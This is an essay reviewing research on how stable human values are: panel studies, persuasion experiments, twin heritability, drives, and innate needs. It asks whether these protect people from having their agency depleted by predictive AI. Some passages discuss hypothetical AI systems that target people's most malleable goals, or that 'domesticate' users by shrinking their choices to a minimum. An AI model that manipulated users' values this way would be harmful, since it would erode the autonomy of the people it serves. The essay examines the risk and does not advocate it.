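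*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reports a second test, with different statistics, that split the measures by panel into 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and updating in 16 per cent, and the rest were unclear. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three measures: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

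This evidence can't show how strongly people tend to return to their earlier opinions, because someone who misreads a question once and answers correctly the next time looks just like someone whose opinion has shifted and returned. The first method also can't detect an influence that moves everyone equally in one direction, as a technology used by nearly everyone might. The second method partly addresses this problem, since a model with no lasting change in individuals and no change in the average fitted 83 per cent of the cases acceptably. But each panel lasted only four years, and most of the questions concerned opinions and habits rather than values in the strict sense.

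Longer panels show more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running studies from five countries and 428 measures, and finds strong evidence that people continue to change in lasting ways throughout their lives. These changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 measures, reaches a similar conclusion and attributes the earlier dispute to confusing whether people change with how much they change.

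### Why societies change more than their members

In 1972, according to Kiley and Vaisey, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few people held this view that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A country can change this much even if its adults hardly ever change their minds, because new generations replace old ones. Suppose people form an opinion by the age of 18 and keep it for 60 years of adult life. After 30 years, about half of the adult population is new. If a fifth of the older generations approve of something and four-fifths of the newcomers do, approval rises from 20 to 50 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind.

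Support for legal marijuana and support for gay marriage both grew over the years of the panel surveys. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, while support for legal marijuana grew mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

Stable adult values are therefore only a partial safeguard against depletion. A technology might barely affect the values of anyone over 30 and still transform a society's values within two generations by changing what children and teenagers come to care about. The Dutch and German panels both show that young people's values change most. A study that followed only adults for a decade could find stable values throughout and miss this change.

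Historically, societies seem to have gained or broadened values as well as lost them, though. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, points out that chastity has lost much of its moral weight in Western countries since the 1960s, and that people in England no longer attach moral weight to being born outside marriage. Over the same period, sustainability became a widely shared value, and privacy, once a matter of physical space, came to cover information as well. The depletion argument requires predictive technology to push mostly towards loss, which earlier influences didn't consistently do.

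### Liking what is familiar

Laboratory studies can show how much deliberate influence adds to these changes, which no experimenter caused. The simplest such influence is repetition. In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that the more often people had seen a nonsense word, a Chinese-style character or a photograph of a stranger, up to 25 times, the more favourably they rated it. Seeing it was enough, without any reward or argument, and this became known as the mere exposure effect.

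Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 experiments found a modest average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, and liking tended to peak after ten to twenty showings. In 2017, Matthew Montoya and colleagues fitted curves to results from 81 articles and found that liking first rose with repetition and then fell, at least for things people saw rather than heard. These findings count against the idea that influence keeps growing with repetition. But a feed can show a thousand different videos that all favour the same way of living, and these experiments don't show whether people tire of that too.

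A related method, evaluative conditioning, pairs something neutral with something people already like or dislike. For example, people come to like an unfamiliar logo more after seeing it next to smiling children. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues combined 214 studies in 2010 and found a moderate average effect of about half a standard deviation. The effect was larger when people had noticed the pairing, and smaller after they had repeatedly seen the neutral item on its own.

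Most of these experiments measure liking soon after exposure, and they use things nobody had an opinion about beforehand. They show that it is easy to give people a preference where they have none.

### Choices that change the chooser

A choice can also change what a person prefers afterwards. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm had 225 women rate household products such as toasters and then choose one of two to take home. When they rated the products again, they gave the one they had chosen a higher rating than before and the one they had turned down a lower rating. Psychologists' explanation was that the women were justifying their decisions to themselves, and for half a century they used versions of the experiment to study how people do this.

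M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the result could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a woman slightly prefers the toaster to the lamp, but her first ratings are imprecise and she gives both a 5. Her choice of the toaster reveals the preference that the ratings missed. When she rates them again, she will probably rate the toaster higher, because she preferred it from the start. Chen and Risen confirmed this by having people rank the items twice before choosing. The same gap appeared between the two rankings, so the choice could not have caused it.

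Chen and Risen were right about the flaw in the method, but the effect is real. Researchers have since designed experiments that avoid the flaw. In 2021, Maya Enisman and colleagues combined the results of 43 such experiments and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. In one of the few long follow-ups, Tali Sharot and colleagues found that choices between holiday destinations still affected people's ratings of them about three years later.

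People will even defend choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to swap the photographs, then asked participants why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for the choice, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

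Before the Swedish election of 2010, Hall and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a survey on the issues that divided the left and right, so that their totals favoured the other side. People caught only about a fifth of the altered answers, and nearly half the participants were then willing to consider voting for the other coalition. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested whether such changes last, in two experiments with 140 and 232 people. Participants corrected about half of the false answers. Their attitudes on the altered issues moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was larger when participants had been asked to explain the false answer.

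This is the closest of these methods to what a predictive system could do, because such a system can tell a person what she likes. If the delivery app labels her a noodle lover, she may find reasons to agree. But a week is a short time, and an opinion on one tax or law is much narrower than a value.

### Trying to change values themselves

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change people's values. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* explains that he thought people change their values only when they notice a conflict with how they see themselves. In the late 1960s, he had students rank eighteen values, then showed them that students at their university had typically placed freedom far above equality. He suggested that these students cared a lot about their own freedom and much less about other people's. A control group only ranked the values.

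More than a year later, the confronted students still ranked equality higher than they had before the session, which had lasted less than an hour. When a civil rights organisation wrote to students from both groups asking them to join, more than twice as many of the confronted students responded. The session seemed to have changed both how much they valued equality and what they did. On the questionnaire, though, students could easily see which answer Rokeach approved of. The responses to the letter are better evidence, because the letter came from someone else and joining cost money.

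In 1979, Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube tried the method on a much larger audience. They broadcast a half-hour programme, *The Great American Values Test*, on all three main television networks in one area of Washington State, while a similar city nearby did not receive it. The presenters discussed how Americans ranked freedom, equality and a beautiful environment. People who watched without interruption later ranked the target values higher and gave more money to related causes. But viewers chose whether to watch to the end, and those who did may already have been more inclined to give. Because the study compared only two areas, any local difference could also have affected the result.

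More recent trials have used random assignment and Schwartz's questionnaires. In 2014, Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv reported three experiments in which a half-hour exercise led students to argue for the importance of caring about others. The students' benevolence scores rose, and the increase was still measurable four weeks later. Lake and colleagues suggest that benevolence may be easier to change than most values, because it doesn't become more stable as people prize it more. Most other experiments on value change have also used university students, who are at an age when values are still changing.

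### From tastes to values

The table sorts these findings by what the researchers tried to move and by how long they showed the change to last.

| Influence | Target | Size of effect | Longest follow-up mentioned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Taste for unfamiliar things | Correlation of 0.26 | Usually soon after exposure |
| Evaluative conditioning | Liking for neutral things | About 0.5 standard deviations | Usually soon after pairing |
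| Making a choice | Preference between similar options | About 0.4 standard deviations | About three years |
| Choice blindness | Political attitudes | About half of false answers uncorrected | One week |
| Self-confrontation | Ranking of equality and freedom | More than double the response to a letter | More than a year |
| Benevolence exercise | Value of caring for others | Measurable rise in scores | Four weeks |

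The finding that preferences are easily moved may not extend to values, since there are good reasons to doubt that values are just larger preferences. The experiments on taste use things that people have never seen, or options that they rate almost equally, so a small push is enough to change their preference. A value such as honesty is backed by years of choices, friendships and self-respect. The results from Australia also suggest a difference, since people's most important values were usually the most stable.

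Part of the contrast is a matter of definition, however. Stockard et al. (2014) quote Rokeach's description of values as enduring beliefs. If only enduring beliefs count as values, then anything a feed changes counts as a preference by definition. It is more useful to ask whether the things a person now lives by would survive the influence, whatever we call them.

Ammann considers a related objection, that only shallow values change while the fundamental ones behind them stay fixed. Someone who learns to love poetry, for instance, may only have found a new source of pleasure. If "fundamental" just means harder to change, the objection fits the evidence well, but values are still malleable to different degrees. If it means that some underlying value never changes, no questionnaire could refute the objection, because any change could be interpreted as a new way of pursuing that value.

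The experiments show that values can change, sometimes with surprisingly little effort. But the experiments moved people towards equality and kindness, which most participants already approved of and could be glad to value more. There is little direct evidence on influence that makes people care less, partly because an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a study that tried to make students stop caring about their friends.

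The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to years of personalised influence and then checked whether their core values changed. The panels follow people for decades but don't control what influences them. The experiments do control the influence, but only for an hour, and they follow people for a few weeks or, at best, a few years. A study that filled this gap would also need unadjusted ratings and some record of people's behaviour, or it could miss someone who had come to care less about everything.

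## What biology holds fixed and what it leaves open

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut and colleagues consider, as a limitation of their argument, the objection that no amount of persuasion could overwrite the need for food and sleep, or possibly for sex and company. They partly agree. They think malleability is a matter of degree, since hunger is very hard or impossible to change but a wish for a particular food is more flexible.

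They don't find this reassuring, because fixed drives might make a person's other concerns easier targets. An unsafe AI system might learn which human goals are easiest to change and put pressure on those, leaving hunger alone. Even if people will always need company, the system could reduce their relationships to a "minimum acceptable" level that only just meets that need.

The answer therefore depends a lot on what besides hunger is hard to change. Twin studies seem the obvious place to look, because they estimate how much genes influence people's values.

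### What twins show about values

The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences between people. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike, genes are the likely reason.

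The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* sets out the simplest calculation. If *I* is the correlation between identical twins on some trait, and *F* is the correlation between fraternal twins, then:

genes = 2 × (I − F)

shared environment = 2 × F − I

everything else = 1 − I

"Everything else" includes experiences that twins don't share and measurement errors. In the encyclopedia's invented example, identical twins correlate at 0.95 in height and fraternal twins at 0.55. These correlations imply that genes account for 80 per cent of the variation in height, the shared environment for 15 per cent and everything else for 5 per cent.

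Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. For self-direction, identical twins correlated at 0.38 and same-sex fraternal twins at 0.19. Doubling the difference gives a heritability estimate of 0.38 and leaves no effect of the shared environment. Their fuller model, which also used the parents' answers, gives 0.39, or 0.62 after correcting for unreliable measurement. Across eight values, the average heritability was 0.26, or 0.37 after correction. Achievement had the highest uncorrected figure, at 0.47, and security the lowest, at zero.

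The parents' influence, apart from their genes, explained only about 1 per cent of the differences between children. About half of the differences, even after correction, came from experiences the twins didn't share. This may not hold for every outlook on life. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, another twin family study, finds that parents do pass on authoritarian attitudes through the environment, though not a preference for hierarchy between groups.

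*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews all the published twin studies of values. The statistically significant heritability estimates range from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent, and experiences that twins don't share contribute to every value. Temperament may be one route from genes to values. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) used a score that adds up many small genetic differences linked to neuroticism, a tendency to worry and get upset. The score was also associated with which values people put first.

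Even if self-direction is 62 per cent heritable, that does not mean a predictive system can influence only the other 38 per cent.

### Why a heritable trait can still change

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) that a simple change in the environment could completely alter a trait even if its heritability were 1.0, the highest possible. Otherwise, he pointed out, nobody could treat an inherited disorder of metabolism. Children with phenylketonuria, for instance, inherit an inability to break down one component of protein. Most of them develop severe intellectual disabilities on an ordinary diet, but most don't if they start a special diet soon after birth, even though their genes are the same.

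Heritability describes differences between people only in the conditions they have actually lived in. To know what would happen to all of them in other conditions, Lewontin says, we need a "norm of reaction", a record of how each genetic makeup turns out in each environment.

Suppose two women live in a town where people make most of their own decisions. One scores 5 for self-direction and the other scores 4, and the difference is entirely genetic, so heritability is 1. Then everyone in town starts using an app that makes their decisions for them, and the women's scores fall to 3 and 2. Heritability is still 1, because the one-point difference between them is still entirely genetic, but each woman has lost two points. A twin study done in the town either before or after the app arrived would not have detected that loss.

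Kiley and Vaisey's first method had the same weakness. A feed that treated each twin differently would at least show up in "everything else", but so would the twins' friends, illnesses and careless answers to the questionnaire.

Height shows how large such a hidden change can be. Twin studies usually put its heritability at about 80 per cent. Yet according to *A century of trends in adult human height*, which draws on measurements of more than 18.6 million people, South Korean women born in 1996 were 20.2 centimetres taller on average than those born in 1896. The increase for Iranian men between the same birth years was 16.5 centimetres. A century is far too short for genetic change to explain this, and most researchers credit better food and health. Height hardly changed in some countries in sub-Saharan Africa and in South Asia.

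Height may also have a ceiling. *Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?* reports that average height has levelled off for about three decades in the tallest populations of Europe and North America, and suggests that they are nearing an upper limit. The levelling off could also mean that children's food and health have stopped improving there. Either way, the heritability of height did not indicate where a ceiling might be. Evidence of a possible ceiling appeared only after living conditions had improved for generations, and nobody has a comparable record for values.

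Lewontin also points out that a trait may vary little in the conditions that were common in a species' past, and much more in new ones. The values that stayed stable through ordinary life in the Dutch, German and American panels may therefore not stay stable in an unfamiliar environment. It is debatable how unfamiliar a recommendation feed is compared with a city or a television set.

A trait with low heritability can still be hard to change. Almost everyone is born with two legs, and most people with fewer lost one or both to accident or illness, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. But upbringing can't make a child grow a third leg. A heritability of zero for security also doesn't show that biology has nothing to do with children's wish to be safe. Twin studies explain differences between people, so they reveal little about motives that everyone has. To learn how far those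 motives can change, we need cases in which people or circumstances pushed hard against them.

### Drives that come back

In the winter of 1963–64, Randy Gardner, a 17-year-old in San Diego, stayed awake for 11 days for a science fair project. He then slept for more than 14 hours and soon returned to roughly his usual sleep, so going without sleep had not reduced his need for it.

In 1944 and 1945, the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues in Minnesota studied hunger by feeding 36 healthy volunteers, all conscientious objectors, about half their usual food for 24 weeks. The men lost around a quarter of their weight. They thought and talked about food constantly, and some collected cookbooks. When they could eat freely again, several ate far more than they had before the experiment.

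These drives have a strong restoring force, and for practical purposes there is also a hard limit, since no known experience abolishes the need to eat or sleep. But the Minnesota men also lost interest in sex, and many withdrew from company and from their studies. Hunger had caused them to lose concerns, in the sense used earlier. Most of these interests came back as the men regained weight. A drive with a strong restoring force can thus crowd out interests with a weaker one.

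The body can create a desire that contradicts what an animal has learned. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported an experiment in which a lever slid out of the wall just before rats received a squirt of water nearly three times as salty as the sea. The rats hated it and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that depleted their bodies of sodium, a state they had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it. They had not tasted salt in this state, so they could not have learned that it would now be pleasant.

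People can have a similar appetite for salt. In 1940, Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter described a boy of three and a half who ate salt by the spoonful. Doctors put him on an ordinary hospital diet, and he died within a week. His adrenal glands had been failing, which made his body lose salt, and his craving had kept him alive.

The salt experiment is perhaps the most impressive evidence for biological protection, because the rats came to want salt overnight after a lifetime of bad experiences with it. They did not need to remember ever having liked it. If something similar protected friendship or honesty, a person could recover them even after years of learning to do without. But the body monitors its sodium level, and researchers know of no similar mechanism for honesty. Some psychologists argue that autonomy and relatedness do have one, because they are innate needs.

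### What animals learn easily

Biology can also shape a motive by making some lessons easier to learn than others. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a clicking noise with each lick. They then made some of the rats sick, with X-rays or a drug, and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been sick later avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. All of them had met the same signals, so the rats must have been readier to connect tastes with sickness, and sights and sounds with pain. The psychologist Martin Seligman later called this readiness "preparedness".

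This is a bias in learning. It doesn't fix what a rat will like, since a rat that never gets sick after drinking sweet water will go on liking it. A bias can also help someone who is trying to influence others. If people readily learn to care about their standing in a group, they will easily learn to care about follower counts when a feed displays them.

In 1961 Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, described a stranger difficulty. They trained animals for shows and advertisements, and had worked with more than 6,000. In one act, a pig had to pick up large wooden coins and drop them into a piggy bank to get food. The pigs learned quickly, but over the following weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them with their snouts and toss them into the air. A raccoon that was supposed to put two coins in a box rubbed them together instead, as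 raccoons do with food. These habits delayed the animals' meals, and making the pigs hungrier made their habits worse.

The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". It looks like a restoring force, because the trained behaviour slid back towards something older even though the rewards continued. But the pigs had only learned a trick and had no lasting attachment to carrying coins, so their drift tells us little about whether a person who has come to love chess will drift back to something more natural. People who have learned to read, for example, don't usually drift out of it.

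### Sexual orientation and family ties

The objection in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* also mentions sex and social relationships. In each area, some people have spent years trying to change what others wanted.

During the twentieth century, doctors and religious groups tried to make gay people heterosexual with talk, prayer, hormones, nausea-inducing drugs and electric shocks. Many of the patients were desperate for it to work. In 2009, a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the research and concluded that such efforts were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. The best-known evidence on the other side was a 2003 study by the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who interviewed 200 people who said they had changed. In 2012 he apologised and withdrew his interpretation of their accounts as evidence of change, because he had no way to tell whether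 they were true.

This is the nearest thing to a hard limit on a motive that matters deeply to how people live. It is more than a bodily need, since it affects whom a person falls in love with. The evidence can't rule out that some influence would work, but heavy pressure consistently failed.

Sexual attraction can still change without anyone forcing it. The psychologist Lisa Diamond followed 79 women who did not call themselves heterosexual, and over ten years about two-thirds of them changed how they described their orientation at least once. Some of these changes were only in the label, but others reflected new attractions. A motive can apparently change on its own and still resist outside attempts to push it in a particular direction, which is reassuring if the worry is that technology will steer people's motives.

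For much of the twentieth century, most kibbutzim, Israel's collective farming communities, raised their children communally. The children slept in a children's house with a caregiver or night watch and spent a few hours with their parents in the afternoon. The founders hoped, among other things, that loyalty to the community would weaken family ties, but those ties proved stronger than they expected. Parents, especially mothers, campaigned to have their children sleep at home, and by the end of the 1990s communal sleeping had practically disappeared.

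This looks like a restoring force that worked over generations. Children seem to have felt the strain as well. In 1994, Abraham Sagi and colleagues reported that 48 per cent of the communally sleeping infants they tested were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80 per cent of kibbutz infants who slept at home. But nearly half of the communally sleeping infants still formed secure attachments, and the arrangement lasted for decades, so this doesn't look like a hard limit. Biology was also not the only pressure on the arrangement. Nearly everyone else in the country raised children at home, and a financial crisis in the 1980s weakened the collective way of life in general. If a technology changed family life everywhere, people would have no such neighbours to compare themselves with.

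### Refusing a drive

In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death, dying after 46 to 73 days without food. People who fast completely often say that the worst hunger passes after some days, so the strikers may not have felt it throughout. But they still had the drive to eat. Their bodies were consuming themselves for lack of food, and strikers who gave up the protest ate again.

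Celibates do something similar for longer. A nun who keeps her vow for fifty years may feel desire for many of those years. Richard Sipe, a psychotherapist and former priest, estimated in 1990 that only about half of American Catholic priests were practising celibacy at any given time. His estimate may be too low because it came partly from priests who had sought therapy, but it still suggests that a vow doesn't remove the desire.

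These people kept to a value while a drive pulled the other way. In one respect, that should worry critics of Mitelut and colleagues. If a political cause can get a man to refuse food until he dies, then the permanence of hunger doesn't guarantee how people will act, and a sufficiently persuasive influence could make someone act against a drive without removing it.

The same cases also count against the idea that values are weak unless biology protects them. The prisoners' cause was learned, not genetically specified, yet they held to it against one of the strongest human drives. Some learned values can evidently become very hard to change, at least in people who have organised their lives around them. On this evidence, a continuum from fixed biology to flexible culture misplaces some learned commitments.

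### Changing the body instead

A hard limit on influence through experience need not stop drugs and electrodes, which act on the body directly.

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with drugs called dopamine agonists, which imitate a chemical messenger that the disease depletes. Some patients with no previous interest in gambling start to gamble heavily after taking them. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported the results of screening 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, shopping, sex and eating. About 17 per cent of those taking an agonist had at least one of these problems, compared with 7 per cent of those not taking one. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. But in many cases the behaviour began after the patient started the drug and stopped when the dose was reduced, which is hard to explain unless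 the drug caused it.

Electrical stimulation can also change tastes. In 2014, Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys described a Dutch man who had electrodes implanted deep in his brain to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had been a moderate fan of the Rolling Stones and the Beatles. Some months after the treatment began, he heard a Johnny Cash song on the radio, and from then on he listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This is a single case, and it involved a preference rather than a value, but the effects of persuasion can rarely be switched on and off in this way.

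Even hunger, the best candidate for a fixed drive, is adjustable. Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and many people who take it say they have stopped thinking about food all day. It may also reduce other cravings. In a trial that Christian Hendershot and colleagues published in 2025, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on the days they drank, though they didn't drink on significantly fewer days. The trial was small and short, and larger ones are needed to find out whether the effect lasts.

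Semaglutide seems to suppress the drive to eat during treatment without resetting it. John Wilding and colleagues followed people for a year after they stopped taking the drug and found that they regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

None of this contradicts the claim that experience can't abolish hunger. But what people experience can lead them to change their bodies. The delivery app can't remove the woman's hunger directly, but it could show her an advertisement for a drug that reduces it, and she might buy the drug. She might also be much better off, as many patients are, so a change in a drive need not be a depletion.

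### What the genome can specify

Hunger and salt appetite depend on signals the body produces. Most of what people value depends on ideas they have to learn before they can care about them, such as justice or a promise. Could the genome influence these values at all?

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues that the genome mostly couldn't specify human values directly. Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants a neural network to care about trees. The network may well form a concept of a tree during training, but the engineer can't know before training where in the network the concept will be or what form it will take, so she can't write a program that detects when the network is "thinking" about trees. Similarly, the genome would have to wire up a brain to fear death before that brain had any concept of death,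 and without knowing which neurons would later carry it.

The nerves from the eye arrive in predictable places in the brain, so Turner accepts that the genome could build a simple detector for cute faces, connect it to those nerves and have it trigger a reward. He infers that the genome supplies fairly simple machinery of this kind and a system for learning, and that a person's values develop from what the two produce during that person's life.

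Turner argues against the reply that the genome could still find learned concepts if they formed in about the same place in everybody. The brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it. Blind people still care about others, so such a circuit can't be the reason why. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some workaround at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a conversation with another researcher, and lowered it to 3 a few weeks later.

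Commenters on the post suggested ways around the obstacle. One noted that animals regulated their food, temperature and mating long before they had complex brains, so the genome could connect a newer, learning brain to these older systems through bodily sensations, without locating any concept. Another pointed to imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird becomes attached to the first large moving thing it sees. The genome supplies only a rough detector, which is good enough at that moment to pick out the mother, and learning fills in the rest. This method can fail, as it did when goslings that hatched in front of the zoologist Konrad Lorenz followed him instead of their mother.

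Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, rejects the whole approach. In *The heritability of human values*, he objects that genes can shape a brain without any access to the finished organ, just as they shape a spine or retina, because variants that happen to build a better one spread. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied that they accept that genes shape values and are asking how. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. High heritability is therefore compatible with Turner's argument, so the twin studies can't settle the dispute.

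Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, takes a position between the two. He agrees that the genome can't pick out which neurons will represent death. But he thinks the innate part of the brain, which he calls the "steering subsystem" and places mainly in the brainstem and hypothalamus, is more intricate than Turner's account suggests. In his comments on Miller's essay, he guesses that the innate reward system would take thousands of lines of code to describe, and that everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. No gene exists for his liking of a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River or his neighbour Dani, but genes for taste and for a sense of beauty probably contributed to the first two.

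According to Byrnes, this system differs between people, changes with age, as it does at puberty, and keeps influencing people throughout their lives. He uses this to explain why many traits become more heritable as people grow up. In his example, a girl named Alice has innate rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she never hears any during her sheltered childhood. When she hears them as an adult, she is drawn to them, and her opinions come to reflect her genes.

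The twin study of authoritarianism doesn't support Byrnes's explanation. Differences in authoritarian attitudes were larger among young adults than among adolescents, but the increase came from environments that twins shared, not from larger genetic differences. The explanation may still be right about other traits.

The dispute matters for depletion because the two accounts differ on how much power biology has over an adult. On Turner's account, values depend heavily on what a person happens to experience, so a technology that controls much of her experience could shape much of what she values. On Byrnes's, she keeps an innate set of rewards that no feed can change, and if her life stops providing them, she will probably feel that something is missing and look for it, which would be a very general restoring force.

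But it would restore the reward, and that may not bring back the original value. A detector for cute faces will respond to a photograph of a baby, and presumably to a thousand photographs. If a stream of pictures supplies the reward, the detector itself won't lead anyone to visit their niece. Both accounts allow for this, because in both the genome works through signals that only stand in for the things people come to value.

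Miller suspects that the brain's reward circuits evolved to resist outside manipulation, because other people would have exploited any easy way to change what someone wanted. That would give biology a larger role. The idea is plausible, and it fits the failure of efforts to change sexual orientation. But evolution doesn't always produce such defences. Reed warblers still feed cuckoo chicks several times their own size, despite a very long history of being fooled by them. And any defences people do have evolved against other people, who had to persuade through one conversation at a time and forgot most of what they learned.

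## Whether innate needs protect human agency

A rat short of sodium seeks out salt, even salt it has learned to hate. If people reacted the same way to a lack of freedom, that would limit how far predictive technology could deplete their agency. Self-determination theory, a widely used theory of motivation, gives this hope some support because it posits innate psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness.

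### Three needs

In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, the psychologists Deci and Ryan (2000) describe three needs as "nutriments" that people must have to grow and stay mentally well. Competence is the need to be effective in what one does. Relatedness is the need to love and care for others, and to be loved and cared for. Autonomy is the need to act willingly, in line with one's own sense of self. In one of their examples, a man sits down at the piano in the evening and loses himself in the music. He wouldn't enjoy it if someone had forced him to play, or if he couldn't master the piece.

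The theory grew out of experiments on rewards. In the early 1970s, Deci paid students to solve puzzles they already found interesting, and their interest fell below its original level once the payments stopped. Deci and Ryan cite a combined analysis of 128 studies that confirmed the effect, although they acknowledge that it remains controversial. Threats, deadlines and surveillance also reduced people's interest in a task, while offering them a choice increased it.

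Other studies link the three needs to well-being. People who kept diaries for two weeks had better days when they felt more autonomous and competent. In Bulgaria, workers at state-owned companies that still ran largely on central planning were more engaged and better adjusted if their jobs met the three needs. In 2015, Beiwen Chen and colleagues reported a survey of 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Satisfaction of each need predicted well-being in all four countries, whether or not people particularly wanted that need met. This suggests that people could be worse off without autonomy even if technology had depleted their desire for it. However, these studies rely on questionnaires, and cheerful people may rate everything more highly, including their freedom.

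*Relatedness as a contextual catalyst in motor learning* notes that researchers still debate whether the needs are the same in every culture, but that cross-cultural studies generally support the importance of all three. According to *A Validation Study of the Work Need Satisfaction Scale*, collectivist cultures tend to emphasize relatedness more than individualist ones do, but people in both benefit when their needs are met.

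The best-known challenge concerns autonomy. In 1999, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper compared American participants of European and Asian descent. Both groups were least motivated when a stranger chose for them. The European Americans were most motivated when they chose for themselves, but the Asian Americans were most motivated when someone they trusted, such as their mother, chose for them. Deci and Ryan reply that a person can act autonomously by following someone else's decision if she fully endorses it, and that people in some cultures may find it easier to endorse a decision made by their family.

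This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful as a defence of agency. If a daughter can satisfy her need for autonomy by endorsing her mother's choice, the woman with the delivery app can presumably satisfy hers by endorsing the app's choice. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* uses a more demanding definition of agency, which draws on the philosophers Amartya Sen and Philip Pettit. Under this definition, people must be able to choose their goals without being dominated by anyone, and must have the means to achieve them. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes might act willingly and score quite well on a questionnaire about autonomy. Pettit has long argued that such a slave is still unfree, because the master could start interfering at any time.

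### Why people might resist, and why they might not

Deci and Ryan give two reasons to expect resistance. People keep trying to meet their needs and look for new ways when the old ones stop working, so lonely people may seek company and people controlled by others may seek autonomy. They also speculate that a culture becomes less stable if it relies on control or promotes values that conflict with these needs. If so, a technology that deprived people of autonomy would make them unhappy, and they would eventually abandon or change it. The kibbutz parents who campaigned to have their children sleep at home may be an example of such resistance.

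A need can be real without leading to resistance. Deci and Ryan compare psychological needs to a plant's need for water, which we can recognise because the plant flourishes with water and declines without it. But a plant without water can't go and get it. Most of the evidence for their theory similarly indicates that people do worse when their needs go unmet, but doesn't show that they will act to meet them.

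Deci and Ryan themselves say that people respond differently to unmet psychological needs than to hunger. The longer people go without food, the more they think about it and the harder they try to get it. When a psychological need goes unmet, people adapt more readily and may try less to meet it directly. They may turn to "need substitutes", which give some satisfaction without meeting the need. Someone who lacked affection as a child, for instance, might pursue money or an impressive image, and this pursuit can keep her from forming the relationships she needs, even after they become available.

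The evidence for substitutes is suggestive. In a 1995 study, Tim Kasser and colleagues found that teenagers with colder and more controlling mothers cared more about becoming rich, relative to goals such as friendship and personal growth. The study was correlational, so the family's genes or circumstances might explain the link.

Circumstances can also set one need against another. If parents give affection only when a child does as they wish, the child has to give up autonomy to get relatedness. Deci and Ryan report that children raised this way felt less loved and more resentful, but also came to put the same pressure on themselves. Similarly, a woman could give up some autonomy for relatedness if she dislikes what a social network does to her attention but stays because her friends make all their plans there.

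### Domestication

Mitelut and colleagues accept that people may have innate needs, but reply that these protect relative capacities, not absolute ones, and that what satisfies them can change. A need for competence, for example, isn't a need for particular skills or for a particular number of them. A woman who once cooked for twenty people may come to feel just as competent at picking good dinners from an app, especially if nobody she knows cooks any more. She still satisfies her need for competence, even though she can do much less than before.

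This argument depends on distinguishing a need from what satisfies it, as self-determination theory also does. *Satisfied and Secured* explains that the ways of satisfying the theory's three needs may vary between cultures and stages of life. That flexibility lets the theory apply to both monks and traders. It also means that people could still need company even as the company they get shrinks to the "minimum acceptable" level that Mitelut and colleagues describe.

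They call this outcome "domestication". A drawing in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* shows roughly what they mean. In it, a mouse lives on a grid whose squares contain ordinary food, better food, social contact, danger and something unknown. An AI system that wants the mouse to do well removes the harmful squares, then others, until the grid contains only what the mouse needs to survive.

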